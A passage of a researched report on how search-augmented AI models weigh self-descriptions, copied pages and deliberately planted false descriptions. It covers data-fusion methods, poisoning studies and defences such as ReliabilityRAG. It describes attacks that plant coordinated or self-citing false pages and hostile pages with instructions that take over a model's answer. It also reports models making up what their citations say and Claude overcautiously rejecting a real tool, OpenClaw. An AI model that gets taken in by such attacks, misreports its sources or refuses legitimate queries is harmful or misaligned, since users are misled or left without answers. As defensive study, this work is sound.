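| Germain's hot dog ranking | Reject | It is self-serving and makes claims about other reporters |
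| Sinn Fein's claim to be separate from the IRA | Reject as a statement of fact | It is also a claim about the IRA |
| A paid article on an account posing as a news outlet | Reject | Nobody can tell who is responsible for it |
| PayPal's old article naming Alex Chriss as chief executive | Accept | It was a routine fact about the company |

The conditions mostly agree with the likelihood ratio. They exclude praise, because companies publish it whether or not it is true, and allow facts that a company has little reason to invent. They would also have excluded Germain's claim, although his page was clearly authentic.

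The PayPal article meets all five conditions but is still wrong for a reader in August 2026. None of the conditions covers the age of the material. Wikipedia's editors can update an article when a company changes its chief executive, but an AI system applying the same conditions would also need to check the date.

The fifth condition causes a different problem. If nearly everything about a small company comes from its own website, Wikipedia can choose not to have an article about it. But a search-augmented model asked about the company has to reply, even if only to say that it found no independent source.

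### The case for using self-descriptions

Ignoring self-descriptions would make many answers worse. A company knows about its new chief executive before any newspaper does, and newspapers often get the news from the company's announcement. A model that cites only the newspaper may therefore still be relying on the company, but with later information and an extra chance of error.

A small organisation's own website may be the only source for some facts about it, such as a local charity's appointment of a new treasurer. AI systems also already mention small companies less often than well-known ones. When users asked for recommendations without naming a brand, Kumar found that household names appeared in 73% of answers on the first day of tracking, compared with 11% for small and niche brands. This gap would probably widen if models did not use what small companies publish about themselves.

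The Ahrefs conference shows how a self-description can supply missing information. It was a new event about search marketing that few other sites had covered. The assistants mentioned it in 66% of answers about the best search marketing conferences, but in only 16% of answers about the best marketing conferences in general. The pages worked much better when the question matched the conference's subject, which is some protection against companies that promote themselves in unrelated fields.

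Self-descriptions can also help people whom an AI system has falsely accused. If Martin Bernklau had written "I am a court reporter, and I covered these trials" on a website, it would have explained why his name appears beside the crimes, and anyone could have checked it against his articles. "I am not a criminal" would have been much weaker evidence, because guilty people write that too.

When a self-description is the only source, a reader should ask whether other sources would exist if it were true. Other sources probably wouldn't mention a charity's new treasurer. But Germain claimed to have won an international contest among technology journalists, who write for a living. If there were a 95% chance that at least one other contestant would have written about a real contest, finding no other report would be 20 times as likely if the contest was invented as if it was real.

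## Agreement between pages, and false descriptions planted on purpose

Nobody vets most web pages, but a reader can compare one page with another. The best argument for trusting descriptions from the open web is that accurate pages agree, while mistakes tend to differ from page to page. For example, a person has only one birthplace, so accurate pages all name the same town, but careless pages will tend to name different towns because there are many wrong ones.

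*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a method for choosing between conflicting sources. Suppose each page is wrong 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent pages will both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (10 × 0.02 × 0.02). If they agree, they are therefore 160 times as likely to be right as wrong. Choosing the most common answer can work even when most pages are wrong. With an error rate of 90%, the right answer would appear on 10% of pages on average and each wrong answer on 9%, so with enough pages the right answer would still be the most common.

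### Independent pages and copies

The argument needs independent sources, meaning sources whose errors do not come from one another or from a common origin. As an invented example, suppose three pages call the architect Paul Lind "a former Olympic rower". Before seeing them, a reader thinks the claim 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a page about Lind would include the phrase 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the three pages are independent, the odds become

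1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16,

or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if two of the pages copied the phrase from the third, they would contain it whether or not Lind ever rowed. Each copy then has a ratio of 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The odds are only even, although the reader has seen the same three pages.

Many real copies fall in between, because writers check some of what they copy. Suppose each writer repeats the phrase unchecked 80% of the time and otherwise does their own research. A copy then includes the phrase 96% of the time if it is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) and 84% of the time if it is false (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), a ratio of 1.14. Two such copies raise the probability from 50% to 57%, so occasional checking helps very little.

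Copying had already spread false reports by 2009. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, and reports of a "second bankruptcy" at United Airlines. The United reports began when an old article about the airline's real bankruptcy in 2002 recirculated in 2008 as if it were news.

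### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Few websites disclose copying, so a program has to infer it. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true facts, which two pages may have got right independently. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Only source 1 is right about all five researchers.

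| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
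| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own. A simple vote therefore gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because each wrong answer gets three votes and no other answer gets more than two. Without sources 4 and 5, the vote is right about everyone except Carey, because the other three sources all give different answers for him. Giving more weight to source 1, which has the best record on the other four researchers, resolves that case too.

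The article's formulas can be applied to a case with an error rate of 20%, ten possible wrong answers, and a copier that copies 80% of its entries. Compared with two independent sources, a source and its copier are 1.2 times as likely to share a true answer, about 40 times as likely to share a false one, and only 0.2 times as likely to disagree. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, so the likelihood ratio for copying is about 94,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and disagree twice, so their ratio is about 0.07.

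Finding the copiers depends on knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by having the program guess the true answers, use them to estimate who copied, discount the copies, and guess again.

The three wrong answers that won the vote were all out of date, a pattern the article doesn't discuss. DeWitt had worked at Wisconsin, Carey at BEA and Halevy at Washington. Three pages written independently in 2004 would all have given these employers, and all would have been wrong a few years later. The method would probably have mistaken the pages for copies. Discounting them would still have been the right decision, but sources can share errors without copying each other.

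### Google's attempt to score the whole web

Dong later moved to Google, where a team tried to do this for much of the web. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a database of 1.6 billion candidate facts, each made up of an entity, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The system gave 271 million of them a probability of at least 90%. These probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the facts given a probability of 90% were true.

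Knowledge Vault removed duplicate sources, then used the square root of the number of sources instead of the number itself, so a hundred pages counted ten times as much as one. This is a crude correction for copying because it treats a hundred independent reports the same as a hundred copies, but it stops heavily repeated claims from overwhelming the rest.

The system also considered how well a claim fitted the facts already in Freebase, a public database that volunteers helped to build. If a program extracted "Kenya" as Obama's birthplace, for example, the fact that he was US president would count against it. This check helps least with obscure people. Even in Freebase, 71% of people had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality.

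In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, the same team (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) ran 12 extraction programs on more than a billion pages. Only about 30% of the extracted facts they could check against Freebase were right. Accuracy generally rose with the number of pages supporting a fact, as you would expect if agreement is a sign of accuracy. But accuracy fell sharply for facts with 1,000 to 1,100 supporting pages, mainly because one program made the same mistake on many sites.

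Only one of the 25 false facts the researchers looked at was on the page. The programs had introduced the other 24, for example by confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel. The sample is tiny and the programs are old, but the result means that the readings have to be independent as well as the pages. A search-augmented model has a version of this problem, because one model reads all the pages. If it takes the reporter's name on a court report for the defendant's, as Copilot apparently did with Martin Bernklau, ten of his articles will seem to confirm one another.

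A later project, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), tried to separate errors on web pages from errors made by the programs that read them. It scored each source by the estimated probability that a fact on it was correct. In outline, the calculation had four steps.

1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
2. Estimate how likely each extracted fact is to be on the page, and how likely it is to be true.
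3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it contains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new figures until they settle.

The article illustrates step 2 with Obama's nationality. Of eight invented pages, four give it as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and produce 12 extractions of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", so a simple count is tied. But the better programs mostly agree, which suggests that many of the "Kenya" extractions are misreadings. Once the system discounts those, "USA" leads by four pages to two.

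The team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. The scores were almost unrelated to popularity. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is, yet all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results suggest that people often link to sites for reasons other than accuracy.

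The method has two gaps that matter for descriptions. It scored only about 6% of the more than two billion pages in the collection. Most of the others had too few facts to judge, and a page about an obscure person is likely to be one of these. The team also had no way to detect copying among billions of sources, so the calculation can give copiers higher scores. In the table of employers above, sources 3 and 4 would look the most accurate because they agree with each other so often, and their higher scores would then give more weight to the mistakes they share.

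### People with only one description

Agreement is least useful for people whom few pages describe. In Radev's newswire collection from 1997 and 1998, 9,053 of the 11,504 people (79%) had only one distinct description. (Radev gives an average of 3.06 distinct descriptions per person, but that figure counts repetitions. The article's own breakdown works out at about 1.4.)

Pages that describe someone in the same words may or may not share a source. Several news agencies may have independently called Richard Butler "chief U.N. arms inspector" because that was his job, or ten articles with the phrase may all have come from one agency. Radev's counts can't separate these cases, and neither can a search-augmented model that retrieves the same words from several sites.

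A single description can look certain because nothing contradicts it. In the Google data, a simple vote gave a fact a probability of 100% when every extraction agreed, often because there were only one or two. Dong and colleagues found that only 56% of these facts were right.

Searching more often may not find more sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI systems that run many searches and write a report. They used 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that the public can write or edit, such as forum threads, made up 17 to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved, and the same few kept reappearing. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about products. When the researchers simulated altering one frequently retrieved page, the systems cited it in 38 to 51% of their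 reports. A report based on many searches can therefore depend on a single page that anyone could have changed.

### When somebody plants the description

A planted description is a false description that somebody publishes so that machines or readers will repeat it. The BBC journalist's hot dog ranking was a harmless example. The argument from agreement fails for planted descriptions because it relies on errors differing from page to page. Whoever plants a description can put the same false answer on as many pages as they can afford.

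Even a small chance of planting limits what agreement can prove. Return to the three pages about Paul Lind, and suppose that none copied from another. If the description is true, all three would contain it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it is false, honest mistakes would put it on all three 0.8% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a false description of this kind was planted, in which case all three pages contain it. The probability of seeing it on all three if it is false rises to

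0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058.

The likelihood ratio falls from 64 to about 9, and the probability that Lind was an Olympic rower falls from 94% to 69%.

More pages can't solve this if the planter could have produced all of them. The probability of seeing those pages if the description is false is then at least 5%, so the ratio can't exceed 20. A reader who starts from odds of 1 to 4 can reach at most 5 to 1, or 83%. To get past that limit, the reader needs a source the planter couldn't have written, such as the official results of an Olympic regatta.

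The 5% is invented, and the right figure depends on what someone stands to gain. Few people would bother to plant a false birthplace for an architect. People have more to gain from a false accusation against a business rival or a political candidate, or from false praise, which the person described is likely to have planted.

There is some evidence of real attempts. After an early version of the study by Zhang and colleagues became public, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with material meant to influence AI answers, and these communities changed how they moderated posts. It is unclear how often such attempts succeed. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences and found none that had tested planted material against a commercial product from start to finish. Researchers have good reason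 not to run such a test, since they would have to put false pages on the live web.

### How models choose between conflicting sources

If models could recognise reliable sources, planted pages would matter less. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They created 7,440 pairs of fact tables about 373 invented people, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. Because the entities didn't exist, the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned in training.

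The researchers asked 13 open-weight models to choose between the two versions, first without naming any sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. They compared the choices to measure how much the source mattered. Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The order was similar across models, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

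This is a sensible starting point for descriptions of who holds an office, since governments usually know who their ministers are. It works less well for contested classifications, because a government that calls an organisation "the political arm" of an armed group may be doing so as part of a dispute with that organisation. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but the gossip sites in Google's study suggest popularity is a poor guide to accuracy.

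Schuster and colleagues then gave the less trusted source more support. They set a government agency's table against social media accounts in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift towards it | Which answer models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, under two different accounts | 34 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, under one account | 30 points | Social media |
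| One table that names two accounts | 6 points | Government |

Repeating the text with no new source changed the models' preference by about 30 points, while adding a second source without repeating the text changed it by only 6. The models seem to have responded mostly to how often the claim appeared and little to how many people had made it, even though a second account should add weight to a claim and a repeated table from the same account should not.

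Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore their original preferences. Training worked better: the researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to respond to a repeated table as the original model did when the table appeared only once. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came when the model compared a government source with no source, and there it kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

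Another limit of the fix is that it teaches a model to ignore repeated text, but not to recognise when two differently worded pages have a common origin. Schuster and colleagues also point out that deleting the duplicate table would have worked in their own test. That is harder on the web, where copies come with new headlines, cuts and additions.

The setting was artificial because the models saw tidy tables and had to pick an answer, while a chatbot can report that sources disagree. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, even though nothing in the unattributed tables could have settled the question. The 13 models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, making them much smaller than today's leading systems.

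### False pages among real search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, came closer to ordinary use. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and let them search. Each question had seven versions, and in six of them the researchers replaced one to three of the real search results with false pages promoting an invented product or service. This made 308 cases for each model, 264 of them manipulated. The researchers counted a case as a false endorsement if the model recommended the invented product or service.

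Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no false endorsements in the manipulated cases, while GPT-5.4-mini made them in 0.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Lighter models usually did worse than larger ones from the same company, so people who use free or cheap services may have less protection. The kind of manipulation mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

| What the false material relied on | False endorsements, average of 13 models |
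|---|---|
| Text hidden from human readers | 0.3% or 2.4%, depending on the text |
| A misleading snippet | 1.2% |
| One source that appeared authoritative | 14.2% |
| Several sources that appeared to agree | 24.8% |
| Sources that cited one another | 37.2% |

The false pages misled models mainly by agreeing with each other, while technical tricks mostly failed. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from agreement. A model that has learned to trust claims with several sources is using a good rule, but the false pages were designed to satisfy that rule.

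The researchers tested this on Gemini 3 Flash. False endorsements rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two apparently distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the false pages in the results. The model treated the apparently distinct sources as independent, although the same party had planted them all.

Manipulation could also affect an answer without getting the model to endorse the false claim. Among failed attempts that used sources citing one another, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the claim. Asking a model to check its own work may not reveal this. On consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that wasn't told about the manipulation rated them at 0.30.

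The two best models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often detected signs of coordination among some pages and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, which suggests that it relied more on stored knowledge. That works for a question about password managers, but a model has no such knowledge about an obscure person.

A smaller test supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues asked both models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that was too new to be well known. With false pages in the results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all 10 cases and Claude in none. Even without the false pages, Claude rejected OpenClaw itself, or the idea of such add-ons, in 8 of the 10 cases, and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave reasonable answers in all 10.

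Claude's suspicion seems to have depended on the stakes. In four of the scenarios, the researchers replaced risky tasks, such as booking flights, with tasks that only involved reading information, and Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw. In another check, it accepted all eight ordinary developer tools. Both tests were very small, but wrongly rejecting true descriptions would also do harm. A new charity or a little-known scientist can look invented, because both have few web pages and no history.

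The harm done by screening out planted descriptions depends on how common they are. Suppose 10 descriptions in 1,000 are planted, and a model that screens for them rejects all 10 but also 5% of the 990 honest ones. It loses about 50 honest descriptions to catch 10 planted ones. That is probably too many for a description like "charity treasurer", but it may be acceptable for "fraudster", since leaving out a true accusation usually does less harm than repeating a false one.

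None of these figures measures how often models repeat false biographies. Chen and colleagues tested recommendations, where an invented product can appear beside real ones without contradicting them. A false claim about who runs PayPal would conflict with other pages, so models should be less likely to repeat it. But there may be no page that contradicts a false accusation against an obscure person, which makes it more like the invented product. The researchers also guaranteed that the false pages would appear in the search results, which someone planting pages on the real web can't do. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

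### Why repetition mattered in one study but not the other

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a single source could reverse a model's preference, while Chen and colleagues found that repetition hardly mattered. The results most likely differ because of how much competing evidence the models saw. In the first study they saw only three tables, so a repeated table made up two thirds of the evidence. In the second they saw up to ten results, most of them genuine, so two extra copies had much less effect.

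The tasks also differed. Schuster's models had to choose one of two answers, so anything that made one slightly more familiar could determine the choice. Chen's models wrote a recommendation in their own words and could ignore the invented product. The search results in Chen's study also had titles and web addresses, which may have made the copies easier to spot.

The choice of models could also explain some of the difference. Repetition affected all 13 models Schuster tested, but Chen and colleagues tested its effect on only one, a newer commercial model. One model is too few to conclude that current models in general ignore repeated sources.

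The studies' findings on distinct sources conflict less than they first appear to. In Schuster's study, two accounts posted identical tables, and the second account added only about 4 points to the effect of repetition. In Chen's study, the distinct sources were differently worded pages of different types, and each one greatly increased false endorsements. Perhaps variety in the text persuades models more than the number of names attached to it, but nobody has tested this by varying the two separately. If this is right, removing duplicate pages would protect against copied false descriptions but not against rewritten ones.

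### Reading pages separately

One kind of defence stops a hostile page from influencing how a model reads the others. The model answers the question from each page separately, and a program then combines the answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with four steps.

1. The model answers the question once for each page, usually ten times in all. The program drops pages that don't contain an answer.
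2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The program finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results.
4. The model writes the final answer from the pages in that group.

Twenty pages have only about a million possible groups, and an ordinary computer can check them all in milliseconds. The slow part is asking the model for a separate answer from each page.

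Shen and colleagues tested the method on writing biographies, among other tasks, and had GPT-4o score the results out of 100. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages.

| Condition | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile page | 81 | 80.1 |
| One hostile page, ranked first | 65.6 | 77.9 |
| One hostile page, ranked last | 9.8 | 79 |

The defence prevented nearly all the damage from attacks and barely reduced quality when there was no attack. An earlier method, which combined answers by voting on keywords, was also robust. But its biographies scored only about 61 even with no hostile page, because voting on single words loses much of what makes a biography useful.

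The fall to 9.8 overstates the danger of a planted description, because the hostile page in these tests contained instructions meant to take over the model's answer. Such instructions can ruin a whole biography, while a false statement would normally make one sentence wrong. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are hostile (two out of ten, for example), or fewer than half if the second model detects contradictions perfectly. The researchers argue that search engines make it hard to get many hostile pages into the top results. This is reasonable for a popular topic, but a search for an obscure person may return only three relevant pages, and one person could have planted all of them.

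The guarantee also assumes that a hostile page contradicts the honest ones. "The chief executive is Alex Chriss" contradicts "The chief executive is Enrique Lores", so the program would detect the conflict. But "Jane Roe is a fraudster" doesn't contradict "Jane Roe is an accountant", so both pages could end up in the same group, and the final biography could describe her as a fraudulent accountant. The defence works better for claims about who holds an office than for accusations or praise. For an accusation, it would be better to require support from a court record or another source that the accuser doesn't control.

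Honest but outdated pages can mislead the program too. If eight results still name Chriss and two name Lores, the program will keep the eight outdated pages as the largest consistent group and discard the two correct ones. One remedy would be to ask for a date with each answer. "Chriss was chief executive in 2024" and "Lores was chief executive in August 2026" don't contradict each other, so the program could keep both and let the model use the later one.

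## Naming the source, and using vetted databases instead

"Chriss was chief executive in 2024" stays true after Chriss has left, because the date limits the claim. Attribution, which means saying in the text who gave a description and ideally when, limits a claim in a similar way. If "David Hale, a leading surgeon" becomes "David Hale, whose clinic calls him a leading surgeon", the writer no longer has to know how good a surgeon Hale is. A more drastic remedy is to stop taking descriptions from the open web and instead use company registers, official lists and other records that somebody checks.

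### What attribution changes

The original sentence about Hale (an invented example) is true only if he meets some unstated standard for a leading surgeon. The new one is true if his clinic uses the phrase about him, and anyone can check that on the clinic's website. Of the five premises, a writer who names and dates the source no longer needs the third and fourth, that the source was right and that the description is still true. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance that the sentence has full support rises from 73% to

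0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

A patient deciding whether to let Hale operate still can't tell from the new sentence whether he is a good surgeon, but now has a reason to discount the praise. Without the attribution, the patient might think other surgeons had praised him.

Naming the source doesn't help when a program misreads it or confuses one person with another. "According to news reports, Ashley MacIsaac was convicted of sexual assault" would be just as false as the version without a source, because the reports were about another man. In Martin Bernklau's case, "according to his newspaper" would have added a false claim about the newspaper. A program can also get the attribution wrong, as the Columbia summary did when it credited the phrase "radical Muslim group" to Reuters.

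Nor does attribution stop an accusation from spreading. "Jane Roe, whom a former partner calls a fraudster" still puts her name beside the word, and some readers will remember the word and forget the partner. The next program to read the page may drop the partner too. (Whether naming the source protects a publisher in court is a separate question.)

Here are three descriptions with the source added, and an alternative that is often better.

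| Problem | Original | With source and date | Often better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | "PayPal chief executive Alex Chriss" | "Alex Chriss, whom a 2024 article on PayPal's site names as chief executive" | "Former PayPal chief executive Alex Chriss" |
| Promotional | "David Hale, a leading surgeon" | "David Hale, whose clinic calls him a leading surgeon" | "David Hale, a surgeon" |
| Accusatory | "Fraudster Jane Roe" | "Jane Roe, whom a former partner accused of fraud in a 2023 lawsuit" | "Jane Roe" |

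If a program can't find out whether Chriss still has the job, the dated description of him is a sensible fallback. The clinic's praise is worth keeping only if the reader needs to know how the clinic advertises. The lawsuit belongs in its own sentence, together with its outcome. If a court dismissed the case in 2024, the version that names the source would be accurate but still very unfair to Roe.

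### Whether AI citations do the same job

Search-augmented models already add links to their answers, but a link is weaker attribution than naming the source in the sentence. If a model writes "David Hale is a leading surgeon" and links to his clinic, the praise still reads as fact. The reader has to look at the link to learn where the claim came from, and the page may not support it.

Amani and colleagues used automated checks to look for support for each claim in two sets of answers, one from conversations that users had donated and one from 1,000 prompts that the researchers sent directly to the companies' models. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and the set. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so the reader had no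 link to the source. On a sample, the automated checks agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

Seo and colleagues started from the citations instead. In spring 2026, they put questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, to models from five companies. The models misrepresented the cited page in 30.6% of citations. In most of these cases (24.5% of all citations), the model had made up what it attributed to the page.

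By this measure about 69% of citations were acceptable, compared with the earlier 30 to 46%. The gap is partly because Seo and colleagues graded only sentences that had a citation, while Amani and colleagues counted every claim, including those with no citation nearby. Descriptions probably do worse than main claims on either measure, though neither team set out to test this. For example, a link after "Leading surgeon David Hale opened a clinic in Leeds" may well support the claim that he opened the clinic but not the word "leading".

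In the Stack Exchange data, 29.2% of citations went to blogs and social media, 21.1% to companies' pages, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. The company share was close to 21% for every model, so AI answers regularly draw on companies' descriptions of themselves. Overall, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable for their subject, rising to 38.3% in fields such as medicine and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63.2% of citations, and forums and blogs were the hardest to retrieve.

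Choosing a different model mostly exchanges one fault for another. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable pages. For GPT-5 the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. Differences between companies, rather than between models from the same company, accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in quality, which suggests that the search system matters more than model size. Most answers contain several citations, so the faults add up. At least one citation was flawed in 71.3% of Claude Haiku's answers and in 96.1% of the worst model's.

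Amani and colleagues found that the cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole, and they treat this as a sign of authority. The celebrity gossip sites in Google's study are a reason to be cautious about equating popularity with authority. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told the models to cite their sources, but how often a model did so did not predict how accurate or well supported its answers were.

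### Whether readers open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview, and they were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%). The 1% figure is slightly too low because the researchers could match only the first three sources in each Overview. They also can't tell whether the Overviews caused the difference, though it remained after they allowed for the type of query and each person's habits.

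Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge whether answers from nine AI systems were accurate, but the students seldom looked at the sources. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. The study is very small, but the students had more reason to check sources than most people, who may skip the links because they have no reason to doubt the answer.

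Surveys suggest higher click-through rates. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 9% of respondents in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. Among those who used chatbots for news, the figure was 42%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. People who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news, and they may overstate how careful they are. Someone who "often" clicks may also ignore most of the links they see.

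A link may do some harm if readers don't open it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing sources beside AI answers made people more confident and seemed to make the AI more credible. Seo and colleagues cite research in which extra citations raised trust whether or not they supported the claim. So a link to the website of Hale's clinic could make the claim that Hale is a "leading surgeon" more convincing to readers who never find out whose website it is. The cited page contradicts most outdated answers, but readers will notice only if they open it.

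There is a strong case for naming the source in the sentence, because every reader then sees it. Readers may still pay it little attention if it sits between commas, where students in Baker and Wagner's study missed more errors. The source is probably harder to overlook when it is part of the main claim, as in "Hale's clinic calls him a leading surgeon".

### Company registers, Wikidata and Wikipedia

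A program could avoid much of this by looking people up in records that somebody maintains. For example, it could check a description such as "director of Acme Ltd" against the United Kingdom's company register, which Companies House runs. But the register used to depend almost entirely on what companies filed. The minister Margot James said in a written answer to Parliament, *Companies* (James, 2017), that Companies House had no power to verify the authenticity of directors, although a company that filed false information committed an offence.

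That changed on 18 November 2025, when identity checks became compulsory for directors and people who control companies. A year later, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The agency had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the checks had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. The checks establish who a director is, but not whether the company is "leading", and they don't cover a chief executive who isn't legally a director.

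Other official lists are narrower. A parliament's list of members can settle whether somebody sits in it, and a medical register can settle whether Hale is a qualified surgeon, but each covers one kind of role in one country.

Wikidata, which supplies facts to Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants, is far broader. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) processed Wikidata's whole edit history up to June 2025, which covered about 121 million items. About 45 million of these are scholarly articles and 8 million are astronomical objects. Even if all the rest were living people, they would be less than 1% of the world's population.

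The records also differ in how fast they change. British companies must report a change of officers within 14 days. Wikidata has no deadline, but anyone can update it at once, and it receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute. Some edits are vandalism. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got "Despacito", a pop song, because someone had altered Bulgaria's entry.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, studied two years of manual edits. Pages about people received about 34% of edits, more than any other kind of page, and editors reversed changes to them 46% more often than changes to other pages. Vandalism in non-English text lasted more than twice as long as vandalism in English. The researchers also built a detector that would let volunteers catch 99% of vandalism by reviewing 29% of edits, compared with 55% under the existing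 system.

Any Wikidata editor can reverse a change, so correcting a mistake is quick if somebody notices it. The process at Companies House is slower and more formal. The agency warns that correcting a director's date of birth may take up to 20 working days. If people disagree about who the director is, its guidance suggests they may need a court to declare the facts, after which the agency removes the false entry.

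Wikipedia has detailed rules, including rules on self-published sources, but enforcing them depends on volunteer editors having time. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had removed 54.9% and added a note about the retraction to 12.2%, but 32.9% were still uncorrected when the researchers collected the data. Articles about famous people probably get faster attention, but a little-known person's biography may go out of date without anything like the public notice that comes with a retraction.

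### Most people are missing

Vetted databases leave out most of the people users ask about, which is the main objection to them. They can also repeat errors from the web, because volunteer editors often rely on web pages. Among the Wikidata entries that editors had marked as deprecated with a stated reason, 5% came from a source known to be unreliable and 4% had merged two different things. A program that checks a web page against Wikidata may be comparing a claim with a copy of the same claim. Company registers also contain information that companies supply about themselves, but a false entry can lead to prosecution, so a register is much better evidence than a website.

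An Icelandic study gives an idea of what a system loses by giving up the web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a public service before the country's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social science students then reviewed most of the answers.

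The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the vetted articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013. But the students objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they found it untrustworthy, compared with 6% of the answers from vetted articles. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the students could mark vetted articles only as out of date. When the vetted articles covered a question, the students considered 87% of the answers fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web.

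A compromise would be to let the model search the web but tell it which sites to prefer. When the Icelandic researchers included a list of trusted sites in the instructions, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. A designer who wants only vetted sources has to enforce that in software.

### When to leave the description out

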